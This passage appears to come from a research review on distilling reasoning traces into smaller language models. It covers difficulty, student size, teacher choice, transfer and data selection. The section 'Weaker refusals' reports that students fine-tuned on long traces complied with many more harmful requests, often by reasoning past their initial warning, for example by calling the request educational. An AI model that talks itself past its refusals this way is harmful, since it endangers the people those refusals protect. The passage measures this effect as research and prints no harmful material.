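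As in the AIME experiments, though, larger datasets also meant more training, from 16 updates for 1,000 traces to 2,000 updates for 128,000 traces. Some of the advantage of easy problems in small sets may therefore come from the shorter training rather than the smaller number of traces. Traces in the top range are also at least 16 times as long as those in the bottom range, so equal numbers of traces contain very different amounts of text.

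Student size may explain why these results seem to conflict with s1 and LIMO, which deliberately chose hard problems for sets of about a thousand examples. Both projects trained a 32-billion-parameter student, and a problem that is hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model may be of medium difficulty for a model that large. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Liu and colleagues didn't test any student larger than 7 billion parameters.

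### Problems with 2 to 20 operations

To find out why the peak moves, Liu and colleagues switched to iGSM, a program that generates arithmetic word problems and their solutions by fixed rules, so no teacher is involved. The program can also set the exact number of operations a problem requires.

In one of its problems, a travel backpack holds 7 calculators, and a multi-day pack holds 8 times as many. A rucksack holds 22 hole punchers for every calculator in those two packs. Each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, so 8 × 7 = 56 becomes 10, the two packs together hold 10 + 7 = 17 calculators, and 22 × 17 = 374 becomes 6. The problem also mentions label makers and binder clips, which do not affect the answer.

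The experiment had three steps:

1. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems with 2 to 6 operations, or 2 to 8, using 2,000 problems at each level. This produced a weaker and a stronger starting model.
2. They fine-tuned copies of each on problems with a single number of operations, varying that number and the amount of data.
3. They tested every student on 50 problems at each level from 2 to 20 operations, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

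The peak appeared again and moved towards harder problems as the data grew. It also moved that way for the stronger starting model.

Separate scores for each test level revealed two kinds of failure. Students trained on fairly easy problems improved on easy test problems but got worse on harder ones, enough to lower their overall score. Liu and colleagues call this the extrapolation gap. Students trained on very hard problems with too little data got worse at every level, including the one they had trained on. Their training loss had levelled off, so they had fitted their examples without learning to solve new problems of the same kind. More data reduced this second failure, the generalization gap, and training on hard problems then began to improve scores on hard tests.

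Liu and colleagues also express the two gaps as a mathematical bound. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the student's expected loss satisfies

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(1/\delta) + \tfrac{5}{2}\ln n + 8}{2n-1}} + C \cdot \mathrm{TV}$$

where *n* is the number of training examples and *C* is the largest possible loss. KL measures how far training has moved the student from its starting point. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the training and test problems differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The square-root term corresponds to the generalization gap and shrinks as *n* grows, while the last term corresponds to the extrapolation gap and does not depend on *n*.

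The bound helps organise the idea but doesn't explain the results. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't imply that harder problems increase KL. It also doesn't distinguish between training levels in their experiment, because the test problems are spread evenly over 19 levels and each student trains on one of them, so TV is 18/19 whether that level is 3 or 15. The evidence for the two gaps comes from the separate scores for each level.

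Dynamic fine-tuning, a change to the training method, provides some further support. It multiplies each token's update by the probability the student already gives that token. Ordinary SFT makes larger updates for tokens the student finds unlikely, but with dynamic fine-tuning a token at 1% gets only about a ninth of the update that one at 90% gets. A student trained this way changes less when its data is full of unfamiliar steps. It did better than ordinary SFT when the problems were too hard for the amount of data, and worse when there was plenty of data. However, Liu and colleagues used a fifth of the learning rate for dynamic fine-tuning, which may account for part of the difference.

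Results from rule-generated problems may not apply to real ones. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, trained small models on puzzles about fictional people, such as finding the nephew of a friend of someone who likes birdwatching. SFT on program-written solutions improved the models on the artificial task but not on real-world questions that require combining several facts. Reinforcement learning on such puzzles improved performance on both. But *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found broad gains in other subjects after SFT on long traces for Countdown problems, which are also artificial. The style of the solutions may matter more than whether the problems are artificial, since a program's solution goes straight to the answer without exploring or checking.

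### Whether longer traces mean harder problems

Liu and colleagues' results on real data depend on trace length as a measure of difficulty, but Kordi and colleagues found length unreliable. They calculated rank correlations (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order) between their difficulty scores and several simpler measures. Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 on MATH, the highest for any measure, but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro and −0.13 on MuSR. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH.

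The conflict is smaller than it looks. MMLU-Pro answers are multiple-choice options, and an option's length has little to do with the reasoning needed to choose it. MATH answers are worked solutions, which are much more like traces, and their length was a fairly good guide.

Liu and colleagues also checked their measure by comparing the length of OpenMath traces with the pass rate of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over 32 attempts at each problem. Problems with longer traces had lower pass rates. They then repeated the main experiment with problems sorted by how often the larger model failed, and again with problems sorted by the student's average loss on the solution before training. The peak appeared both times and moved in the same direction. The best problems were those the larger model failed less than 25% of the time when there was little data, and 25% to 50% of the time when there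 was more, still well short of the hardest problems available.

Pass rates can also mislead, because a model may be able to solve a problem on which its pass rate is zero. *Hard or Just Unreached?* examined GSM8K and MATH problems that four open models had failed in six attempts with random sampling. When the models instead always picked their most likely token, with their internal state slightly altered in five of six attempts, they solved between 10% and 23% of those problems.

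Sorting by pass rate also does not separate the effect of trace length from that of difficulty, because problems that the larger model often fails tend to have longer traces. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews conflicting findings. Shen and colleagues found that trace length matters more than problem difficulty, while Wu and colleagues found that accuracy falls when traces are too short or too long. Yu and colleagues warn that longer traces may also differ in structure, in total amount of text and in the teacher that wrote them. The 12-point drop on OpenScience is especially hard to interpret, because Liu and colleagues checked length against pass rates only for mathematics. The science problems with the longest traces may have been too hard for the student, or their traces may have been poor preparation for MMLU's multiple-choice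 questions.

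## The same data given to four sizes of student

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that larger students can make use of harder problems, but their largest student had only 7 billion parameters. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* compares students with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all trained on the same mathematics traces. The largest became much better at mathematics, programming and science, while the smallest did not improve on most tests. The paper also re-examines two well-known 2025 studies in which SFT carried over poorly to new tasks, and argues that training choices explain part of that result.

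### Four students and one training set

The students were base versions of Qwen3. The training set had 20,480 problems from the OpenR1 mathematics collection, each with one verified trace from Qwen3-32B. Every student trained on the set eight times in batches of 256, for a total of 640 updates. The table gives scores in percent before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions that a program can check.

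| Test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.7 → 5.0 | 11.0 → 30.7 | 12.0 → 47.7 | 14.7 → 66.0 |
| MATH500 | 58.9 → 56.2 | 70.8 → 86.2 | 76.8 → 90.1 | 77.8 → 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.1 → 7.0 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 14.3 → 9.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 41.8 → 63.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 22.0 → 33.7 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 61.8 → 74.4 |
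| IFEval | 35.0 → 33.7 | 49.2 → 47.7 | 54.8 → 56.6 | 64.2 → 68.9 |

The 8B and 14B students started within 3 points of each other on AIME and finished 18 apart. On programming, which the training data didn't cover, the 14B student gained almost 18 points and the 8B student gained a marginal 2. When the group repeated the 14B run with three random seeds, the final scores on these tests varied by less than 2 points, so random variation in training can't explain a contrast this large.

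Gains also rose with size among the older Qwen2.5 base models. On AIME, the 1.5B student gained less than 1 point, the 3B student 3 points, the 7B student 17 and the 14B student 43. But size alone doesn't determine the gain. InternLM2.5-20B, from another developer, gained 15 points on AIME, fewer than the 4B Qwen3 student. The Shanghai group therefore attributes the differences to the student's "capability", which includes what it learned in pretraining. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the main evidence of a model's capability is its score on similar tests.

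Some of the gains outside mathematics are also less impressive than they look. The 4B model scored 14.6% on GPQA-Diamond before training, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it often failed to give a usable answer. The group trained another copy on the same problems with the reasoning removed, leaving only the short worked solution that Qwen3-32B writes after its reasoning. That copy scored 38.2%, about the same as the one trained on full traces, so the long reasoning added nothing for the 4B model on this test. Similarly, the smallest student gained 12 points on MMLU-Pro when trained on full traces and 14 when trained on short solutions.

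### Copying the length but not the method

The Shanghai group thinks small students learn to write at length without learning when to backtrack, check or stop. The main evidence is the length of the students' answers after training, which the table gives in tokens.

| Test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 16,800 | 7,600 | 6,600 | 5,300 |
| AIME 2024 | 29,900 | 23,200 | 19,200 | 16,900 |
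| LiveCodeBench | 28,900 | 22,200 | 17,200 | 12,500 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 28,200 | 18,800 | 14,000 | 9,000 |

Before training, the smallest model's programming answers averaged about 950 tokens. After training, they were 30 times as long and correct slightly less often. On one number theory problem, the trained model found the right set of candidates early on, but then its output repeated dozens of times that it would check 17, 53 and 71, until it reached the token limit. The 14B student checked each candidate, confirmed the result by another method and answered 3.

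The group also compared how well the trained 1.7B and 14B students predicted 11 long traces from the training set. The larger student gave a higher probability to 89% of the tokens. Its probability was at least 2.7 times as high for 9% of them, while the smaller student's was at least 2.7 times as high for only 1%. Among the tokens with a large gap, words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait" appeared most often. The group takes this as a sign that the small student can follow a calculation but not the changes of direction. However, the ranking uses raw counts, and these words are common in any long trace, so a fairer comparison would divide each count by the word's overall frequency.

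Answer length is also hard to interpret because the tests cut off every answer at 32,768 tokens. If the smallest student's finished programming answers were about as long as the 14B student's, about 80% of its answers must have hit that limit. In that case, its score reflects failure to finish as much as failure to reason. The two may have the same cause, but a test that forced the student to answer earlier could have separated them.

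The 1.7B student learned almost no mathematics from the teacher, whether it trained on short solutions or full traces, so length is not its only problem. After training on short solutions, it wrote brief answers and scored 27.1% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 9.4% after training on full traces. But its AIME score stayed at 5.7%, and its MATH500 score rose by less than a point.

The 8B student's weak programming result depended partly on which model wrote the traces. When the group replaced Qwen3-32B's traces with DeepSeek-R1's for 20,000 mathematics problems, the same 8B model scored 42.1% on LiveCodeBench instead of 31.0%, but 40.0% on AIME instead of 47.7%. An 8B model can evidently improve at programming by training on mathematics. Granite-4.1-8B, a base model from IBM, went from 7.8% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench with the original traces, although a starting score that low probably also reflects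 trouble with the answer format.

The group also used the same learning rate and number of passes over the data for every size. The smallest students might have needed different settings, more data or both. The trend also may not apply to other training methods, since the opposite relationship with size has appeared in experiments that train the student to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own text.

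### Worse before better

The scores above are from the end of training, but most fell sharply at first. The table shows the 14B student's scores during training, averaged over the three seeds. One pass through the data takes 80 updates.

| Updates | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per programming answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 800 |
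| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 14,700 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 21,400 |
| 80 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 18,800 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 16,600 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 13,400 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 12,600 |

After 20 updates, the student had lost more than half of its programming score and nearly half of its instruction-following score. Both scores eventually rose above their starting values, but instruction following took more than two passes to do so. Training on mathematics traces would therefore appear to damage instruction following if the student were tested after one pass, but to improve it if the student were tested after eight.

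Answer length rose and then fell over the same period. The most likely explanation is that the student first copied the most frequent features of the traces, such as their length and the words "wait" and "alternatively", and only later learned to use them productively. On one geometry problem, the student at 40 updates derived an equation it couldn't solve, wrote repeatedly that it was stuck and never tried a simpler approach. At 640 updates, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, got a different result by a second method, then found and corrected the error.

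Other students went through the same phase. Granite's MATH500 score dropped from 74.5% to 20.1% after 20 updates, then climbed to 92.9%. Google's Gemma3-27B also ended far above its starting point, but its path was less regular. The pattern may explain why Sun and colleagues' student got worse with 100 traces, because it had received only about 16 updates, close to the point where the 14B student was at its worst.

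### How much data a small student needs

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, found a similar dip when they varied the amount of data. They trained nine instruct models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 8,000 to 220,000 verified R1 traces in mathematics, and averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500.

With 8,000 traces, accuracy fell in all three model families. Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original score, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. Larger students needed less additional data to recover. The 14B student was well above its starting score with 16,000 traces and reached 66% with 32,000, while the 1.5B student needed 32,000 to slightly exceed its starting score. Even with all 220,000, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

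Luo and colleagues explain the drop in two steps. First, students learn to write reflectively. After 8,000 traces, the share of the Qwen students' answers with signs of reflection had jumped from under 5% to about 75%, and in the 1.5B and 3B students these answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. Second, longer answers contain more steps, so there are more chances to make a mistake. Sun and colleagues made the same argument about hard AIME problems.

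Luo and colleagues generated 400 arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations to test the second step without the complications of real mathematics. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 traces lowered its accuracy on these expressions by 30% and lengthened its answers from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Its accuracy gradually recovered with more training data. The result is consistent with errors accumulating in longer answers, but the errors could also have caused the length, because a student that keeps making mistakes and noticing them will write more.

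Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, tried to separate thinking from length by blending the weights of a reasoning model with those of a model that answers briefly, in six proportions. They then trained three instruct models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on each blend's solutions. As the teacher's solutions became shorter, the students' accuracy rose, mostly because more of their answers finished within the limit. But in 41 of 54 combinations of teacher and student, the student scored lower than it had before training, including many cases in which the teacher wrote only short answers. Long text therefore can't be the only thing that harms such small models, and researchers dispute how much of the harm comes from the teacher's strength. The experiment also exposes a weakness in the Shanghai group's interpretation, because the students' reflective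 wording and answer length changed together, so their outputs alone can't show which of the two they had learned.

All these students were instruct models, which had more existing ability to lose than base models. That may be one reason a 14B model got worse after training on 8,000 traces in Luo and colleagues' experiment, while the Shanghai group's 14B base model improved greatly with fewer than 3,000.

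### Repeating examples or adding new ones

That last result comes from a test of whether it is better to train on a few traces repeatedly or on many traces once. The Shanghai group trained Qwen3-14B in three ways, each with 640 updates.

| Training set | Passes | Batch size | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 traces | 1 | 32 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
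| About 2,500 traces | 8 | 32 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| About 20,000 traces | 8 | 256 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

The first two students processed the same number of examples in batches of the same size, but the one that saw an eighth as many different traces did better on all four tests. The AIME result alone would be weak evidence, but the 13-point difference on GPQA-Diamond is in the same direction. The third row suggests that variety still helped when the number of passes was equal, though that student also processed eight times as much text.

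A long trace contains thousands of tokens, many of which the student is unlikely to generate itself, so one pass may not be enough to learn from it. Sixteen passes did no harm when the learning rate fell gradually. But with a constant learning rate twice as high, the AIME score peaked at 57% and ended at 37%, and answers became longer again.

### Two studies in which SFT failed to carry over

The view that SFT memorizes its training data while reinforcement learning teaches general rules comes largely from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), who trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed the tasks' rules.

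In the first task, the model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, a 6, a 5 and a 3, adding the cards works under the training rule (10 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 24). Under the test rule the sum is 27, and a correct solution is (13 − 5) × (6 − 3). The second task was street navigation. The model learned to give directions by compass point and then had to say "left" or "slightly right" instead. In both tasks, the prompt included the rule in force.

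The table shows results under the changed rules, in percent, for text-only versions of the tasks and versions with images. The starting model had already had some SFT, and both methods then used the same amount of compute.

| Task | Start | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
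| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The student's score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, probably because it kept answering in compass points, which the new rule counts as wrong. A loss of navigation ability is unlikely to explain so large a drop. This is a real failure to follow the prompt, and reinforcement learning avoided it, but it doesn't show whether reasoning traces help a student with harder problems. As the Shanghai group points out, Chu and colleagues didn't train on long traces. Their data repeated one fixed rule, and nothing in it rewarded rereading the instructions.

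Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, came much closer to ordinary distillation. They first tested more than 20 public reasoning models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while those trained with SFT often lost some. The public models differed in many other ways, so they trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one on verified traces from Qwen3-32B, the teacher the Shanghai group later used, and the other with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

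| Test | Before | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods worked well in mathematics and science. In other areas the SFT student got worse, most of all on tasks that require little reasoning. When asked to write a resignation email, it departed from the base model's most likely wording at 158 tokens, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", while the model trained with reinforcement learning departed from it at 14.

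Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index:

$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics tests}}$$

On four tests that need little reasoning, the index is −41 for SFT and +29 for reinforcement learning. The index uses relative gains, which are changes in score divided by the original score, so it gives great weight to tests on which the model started badly. CoQA, where the model went from 10.0% to 28.2%, accounts for almost 90% of the +29. The scores themselves are therefore a better guide.

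The Shanghai group repeated the SFT half of this experiment with its own 20,480 traces. After one pass, Qwen3-14B's instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. One pass at a fifth of the learning rate lowered it to 40.5%, close to Huan and colleagues' result. The programming score fell by 3 points at the lower rate but rose by 5 at the higher one. After eight passes at the higher rate, both scores were above their starting values. Insufficient training is therefore a good explanation for the loss in instruction following, and a possible one for the loss in programming.

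Some of the losses in the table are probably due to formatting. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so a score of 2.3% must come mainly from answers that the scoring program couldn't parse. In the Shanghai group's one-pass run, the score on the same benchmark rose from 54.7% to 76.0%. The two groups probably processed long answers differently.

The Shanghai group's experiments refute the claim that SFT on mathematics traces can't improve other skills, but they don't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning transfers better at its best. The group ran both methods on the same problems with equal numbers of updates, and SFT scored 66.0% on AIME against 19.7% for reinforcement learning. But Huan and colleagues had reached 55.7% with reinforcement learning from the same base model, so the Shanghai group's reinforcement learning run was a weak baseline. Equal numbers of updates also don't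 guarantee equal computation.

### What the training text has to contain

The Shanghai group then changed the training text but kept the schedule the same. Besides the full traces and the teacher's short solutions, it tried human-written solutions to the same problems, taken from the NuminaMath collection. These solutions are brief and sometimes skip steps. The fourth set had 20,000 Countdown puzzles with long traces from Qwen3-32B. The AIME and programming scores are in percent.

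| Training text | 14B: AIME | 14B: programming | 8B: AIME | 8B: programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 12.0 | 29.1 |
| Mathematics, long traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 47.7 | 31.0 |
| Mathematics, teacher's short solutions | 17.0 | 40.3 | 13.3 | 31.8 |
| Mathematics, human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Countdown, long traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 26.0 | 32.8 |

Countdown requires only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but training on its traces gave the 14B student just over half the AIME gain that training on mathematics traces did. This training also raised the student's GPQA-Diamond score from 41.8% to 53.0%. The puzzles involve no geometry, number theory or chemistry, so the student must have learned something about how to search for an answer. Part of the benefit may come from reasoning for longer, because its AIME answers averaged 9,300 tokens,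 compared with 3,500 for the student trained on short solutions.

The puzzles taught a method, but they helped only students that had enough knowledge to use it. The 4B student gained 10 points on AIME, while the 1.7B student gained nothing and InternLM2.5-20B gained less than a point. InternLM did improve when trained on mathematics traces, which suggests that it needed the mathematics as well as the method.

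Human-written solutions did the most damage. The 8B student's programming score fell from 29.1% to 7.9%, although the same problems had helped it when Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions. Its mathematics answers became shorter, but its programming answers grew from 1,500 tokens to almost 14,000, so many of them probably never reached a working program. The teacher's short solutions caused no such loss, which rules out brevity as the cause and leaves the quality of the human solutions or their unfamiliar style. Researchers using such data would have concluded that SFT on mathematics harms other skills.

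Transfer also worked from programming to mathematics. The group trained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 programming traces that QwQ-32B had written for the OpenThoughts project. The student reached 66.9% on LiveCodeBench, 12 points more than with mathematics traces, and still scored 60.3% on AIME. Its programming score had first dropped to 16.2%, even though it was training on programming. Guha and colleagues had seen a 7B instruct model lose programming ability after training on mathematics, so strong transfer between the two subjects isn't guaranteed, but a large enough base model can achieve it with enough passes over the data.

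### Weaker refusals

Training on long traces also made the students more likely to help with harmful requests. The Shanghai group gave Qwen3-14B 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The base model complied fully with 20.0% of them, the student trained on short solutions with 23.3%, and the student trained on long traces with 53.7%, although both students had trained on the same harmless mathematics problems. The long-trace student often began with a warning, then reasoned its way to answering, for instance by concluding that the purpose was educational. A keyword search found signs of this in 67% of its responses, against 31% for the short-solution student and 6% for the base model. The group suspects that the student treats a refusal as an obstacle to work around, as it would a dead end in a proof. The keyword counts fit that idea but can't confirm it. The increase in compliance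 is large and resembles the one Guha and colleagues measured in OpenThinker3.

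## Eleven teachers and five students

When the Shanghai group replaced Qwen3-32B with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, the same 8-billion-parameter student did better at programming and worse on AIME. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better* tests the choice of teacher much more widely. In it, researchers at Fudan University and partner institutions had eleven reasoning models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models on each teacher's traces. The best teachers were often small, and one student's score varied by 23 points depending on the teacher. Two OpenAI models were poor teachers, but in a later experiment with about a hundred times as many problems, one of them was a better teacher than R1.

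### Which teachers worked best

The problems came in equal thirds from the MATH collection, from AIME and AMC papers, and from olympiads. Each teacher solved all of them three times, producing three sets of 5,000 traces. The Fudan group kept traces with wrong answers and trained a separate copy of each student on each set, for a total of 165 training runs. Every student made 8 or 10 passes over its data.

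The table shows eight of the eleven teachers and three of the five students. Scores are percentages averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500, with four attempts per question.

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Tokens per trace | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 91.1 | 12,100 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 235B | 91.2 | 12,600 | 71.8 | 45.0 | 22.0 |
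| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 88.3 | 2,600 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 15.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 85.2 | 9,100 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 83.4 | 3,800 | 69.5 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 72.7 | 3,600 | 54.1 | 35.2 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 82.5 | 10,500 | 74.6 | 52.0 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 87.3 | 13,100 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 28.2 |

Four of the five students scored higher with QwQ-32B as their teacher than with R1. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has less than 1% of R1's parameters, also beat R1 for four of the five. The three teachers' results were too close to rank for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, but both smaller teachers beat R1 by 3 to 6 points for the other three students. Guha and colleagues had also found QwQ-32B to be a better teacher than R1. Across all eleven teachers, a teacher's size had almost no relation to its students' scores, and its own accuracy was only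 weakly related to them.

Sharing a model family may explain part of this, since four of the five students and most of the best teachers are Qwen models. It can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking was one of the weaker teachers for most students, and Llama-3.1-8B also learned well from Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

Trace length is another possible explanation. The two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus averaged under 4,000 tokens per trace, while the other eight teachers averaged at least 8,800. These three were the worst teachers for every student except Qwen3-14B, which did slightly worse with Mistral's Magistral-Small than with GPT-OSS-20B. Because the group fixed the number of passes over the data, students of GPT-OSS-120B trained on about a fifth as much text as R1's students.

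The average over four tests also hides how poorly some students did on the harder ones. The group doesn't break down scores by test for each teacher, but it does for students trained on a random mix of all eleven teachers' traces. With that mix, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 22.1%. It scored 50.8% on MATH500 and 29.4% on AMC, but only 5.8% on AIME 2025 and 2.5% on AIME 2024. Differences in its average from one teacher to another therefore mostly reflect the two easier tests. Qwen3-14B scored 46.7% and 59.2% on the two AIME exams, so its average is much more informative about hard problems. The paper also leaves out the students' scores before training, so its results rank the teachers but don't show how much any student gained.

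### Rank and surprisal

Choosing traces with low surprisal, meaning those the student already predicts well, is a common approach but doesn't work well here. For Qwen2.5-7B, Magistral-Small's traces had the lowest average surprisal, but five other teachers produced better students. Traces with very high surprisal produced even worse students.

The Fudan group's solution combines surprisal with rank. A token's rank is its place in the student's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least probable:

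$$\mathrm{Rank}(t) = 1 + (\text{number of tokens more probable than } t)$$

The two measures can differ a lot. A token to which the student gives a probability of 2% always has a surprisal of 3.9, but it might rank second, behind a token that is almost certain, or thirtieth, among many that are about equally likely.

The rank-surprisal ratio of a trace *x* is the sum of its tokens' ranks divided by the sum of their surprisals, with any rank above 100 counted as 100:

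$$\mathrm{RSR}(x) = \frac{\sum_k \min(\mathrm{Rank}(t_k),\, 100)}{\sum_k \mathrm{Surprisal}(t_k)}$$

A lower ratio is better. The cap keeps a few very odd words from dominating the sum, since the students' vocabularies contain over 100,000 tokens.

A fragment from GPT-OSS-20B shows how this works: "Check no extra trick: cross product magnitude?" When the student, Qwen2.5-7B, reads it, "trick" is only its 1,414th choice, with a surprisal of 10.69. The rank is capped at 100, so the token's ratio is 100 / 10.69, or 9.4. After "cross", the word "product" is the student's first choice, with a surprisal of 0.24, which gives a ratio of about 4. "Magnitude" has the best ratio of the three, 1.6, because its probability is only about 2% but it is still the student's sixth choice. Very unlikely tokens raise the overall ratio by adding to the numerator, and very predictable ones raise it by adding almost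 nothing to the denominator.

For a whole dataset, the group averages the capped rank and the surprisal over the tokens of each trace, then over the traces, and divides one by the other. For Qwen2.5-7B, the traces from Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B give

$$\frac{1.869}{0.647} = 2.89 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{5.189}{1.356} = 3.83$$

GPT-OSS-20B's traces have about twice the surprisal but almost three times the average rank. The table lists both figures for other teachers, in order of surprisal.

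| Teacher of Qwen2.5-7B | Average surprisal | Average capped rank | Ratio | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 1.71 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 1.87 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.82 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 3.00 | 47.3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 1.13 | 3.92 | 3.47 | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.24 | 4.56 | 3.69 | 40.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 5.19 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

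The most useful comparison is between QwQ-32B and R1. Their traces are almost equally surprising to the student, but QwQ's tokens rank higher among the student's choices, and the student trained on them scored about 5 points more. The ratio fails to predict student scores at the bottom of the table, where Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus has the best ratio of the last three teachers but produced the worst student.

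It makes sense that a student learns little from text that is very familiar to it, because training on that text barely changes it. Very strange text causes large changes, but many of them go into copying phrases like "no extra trick", which don't help solve a problem. The most useful text would contain steps that the student rarely takes but already gives some probability.

The group illustrated this idea with a simulation in which a student has one dominant habit and one less common habit. The ratio was 1.30 for text that followed the less common habit, 1.69 for text that followed the dominant one, and 2.23 for text unrelated to either. The simulation did not include any learning. The group assumed that text following the less common habit would teach best, then looked for a formula that ranked such text first. It acknowledges that it has no deeper theory for why the ratio works.

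### How strong the evidence is

For each student, the group ranked the eleven teachers by ratio and by the student's final score, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation averaged 0.86 across the five students. Ranking the teachers by surprisal alone gave 0.49, by their accuracy 0.23, and by a count of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore", combined with length, 0.65.

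With only eleven teachers, a correlation of 0.86 for a single student has a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.96. The five students aren't five independent tests, because they share the same teachers and problems. The three teachers with short traces also raise the ratio's correlation, because the ratio ranks them last or nearly last for every student. For the other eight teachers, the published figures give an average correlation of about 0.7, which is still substantial.

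The correlation also depends on the cap. It was 0.70 with a cap of 50, 0.86 with 100, 0.82 with 500 and 0.70 with no cap. The group tested these values on the same results it used to judge the ratio, so some of the 0.86 may come from fitting the formula to these particular teachers.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring the Curriculum*, tried to predict the same thing with a formula combining the quality of the data, its difficulty for the student and the student's ability. Across eight students and five collections of problems, its average correlation with student scores was 0.61, even though they had chosen the formula to maximize that correlation. Quality scores alone reached 0.56. Their teachers were older models that wrote shorter solutions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to expect 0.86 everywhere.

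As a more practical test, the Fudan group used the ratio to select training data, choosing the trace with the lowest ratio from the 33 available for each problem. Qwen3-14B scored 78.6% after training on these traces, compared with 70.2% for randomly chosen traces and 77.4% for traces from its best single teacher. The five students averaged 51.3%, but using Qwen3-4B-Thinking as the teacher for all of them would have given 50.4%, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding bad teachers.

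The ratio is also less specific to each student than it seems. When the group calculated it with Qwen3-14B and used the result for all five students, the correlation fell only to 0.79, so much of what the ratio measures must be common to all of them. Scoring 5,000 traces takes only about an hour on one GPU, and 200 traces per teacher were enough to rank the teachers equally well.

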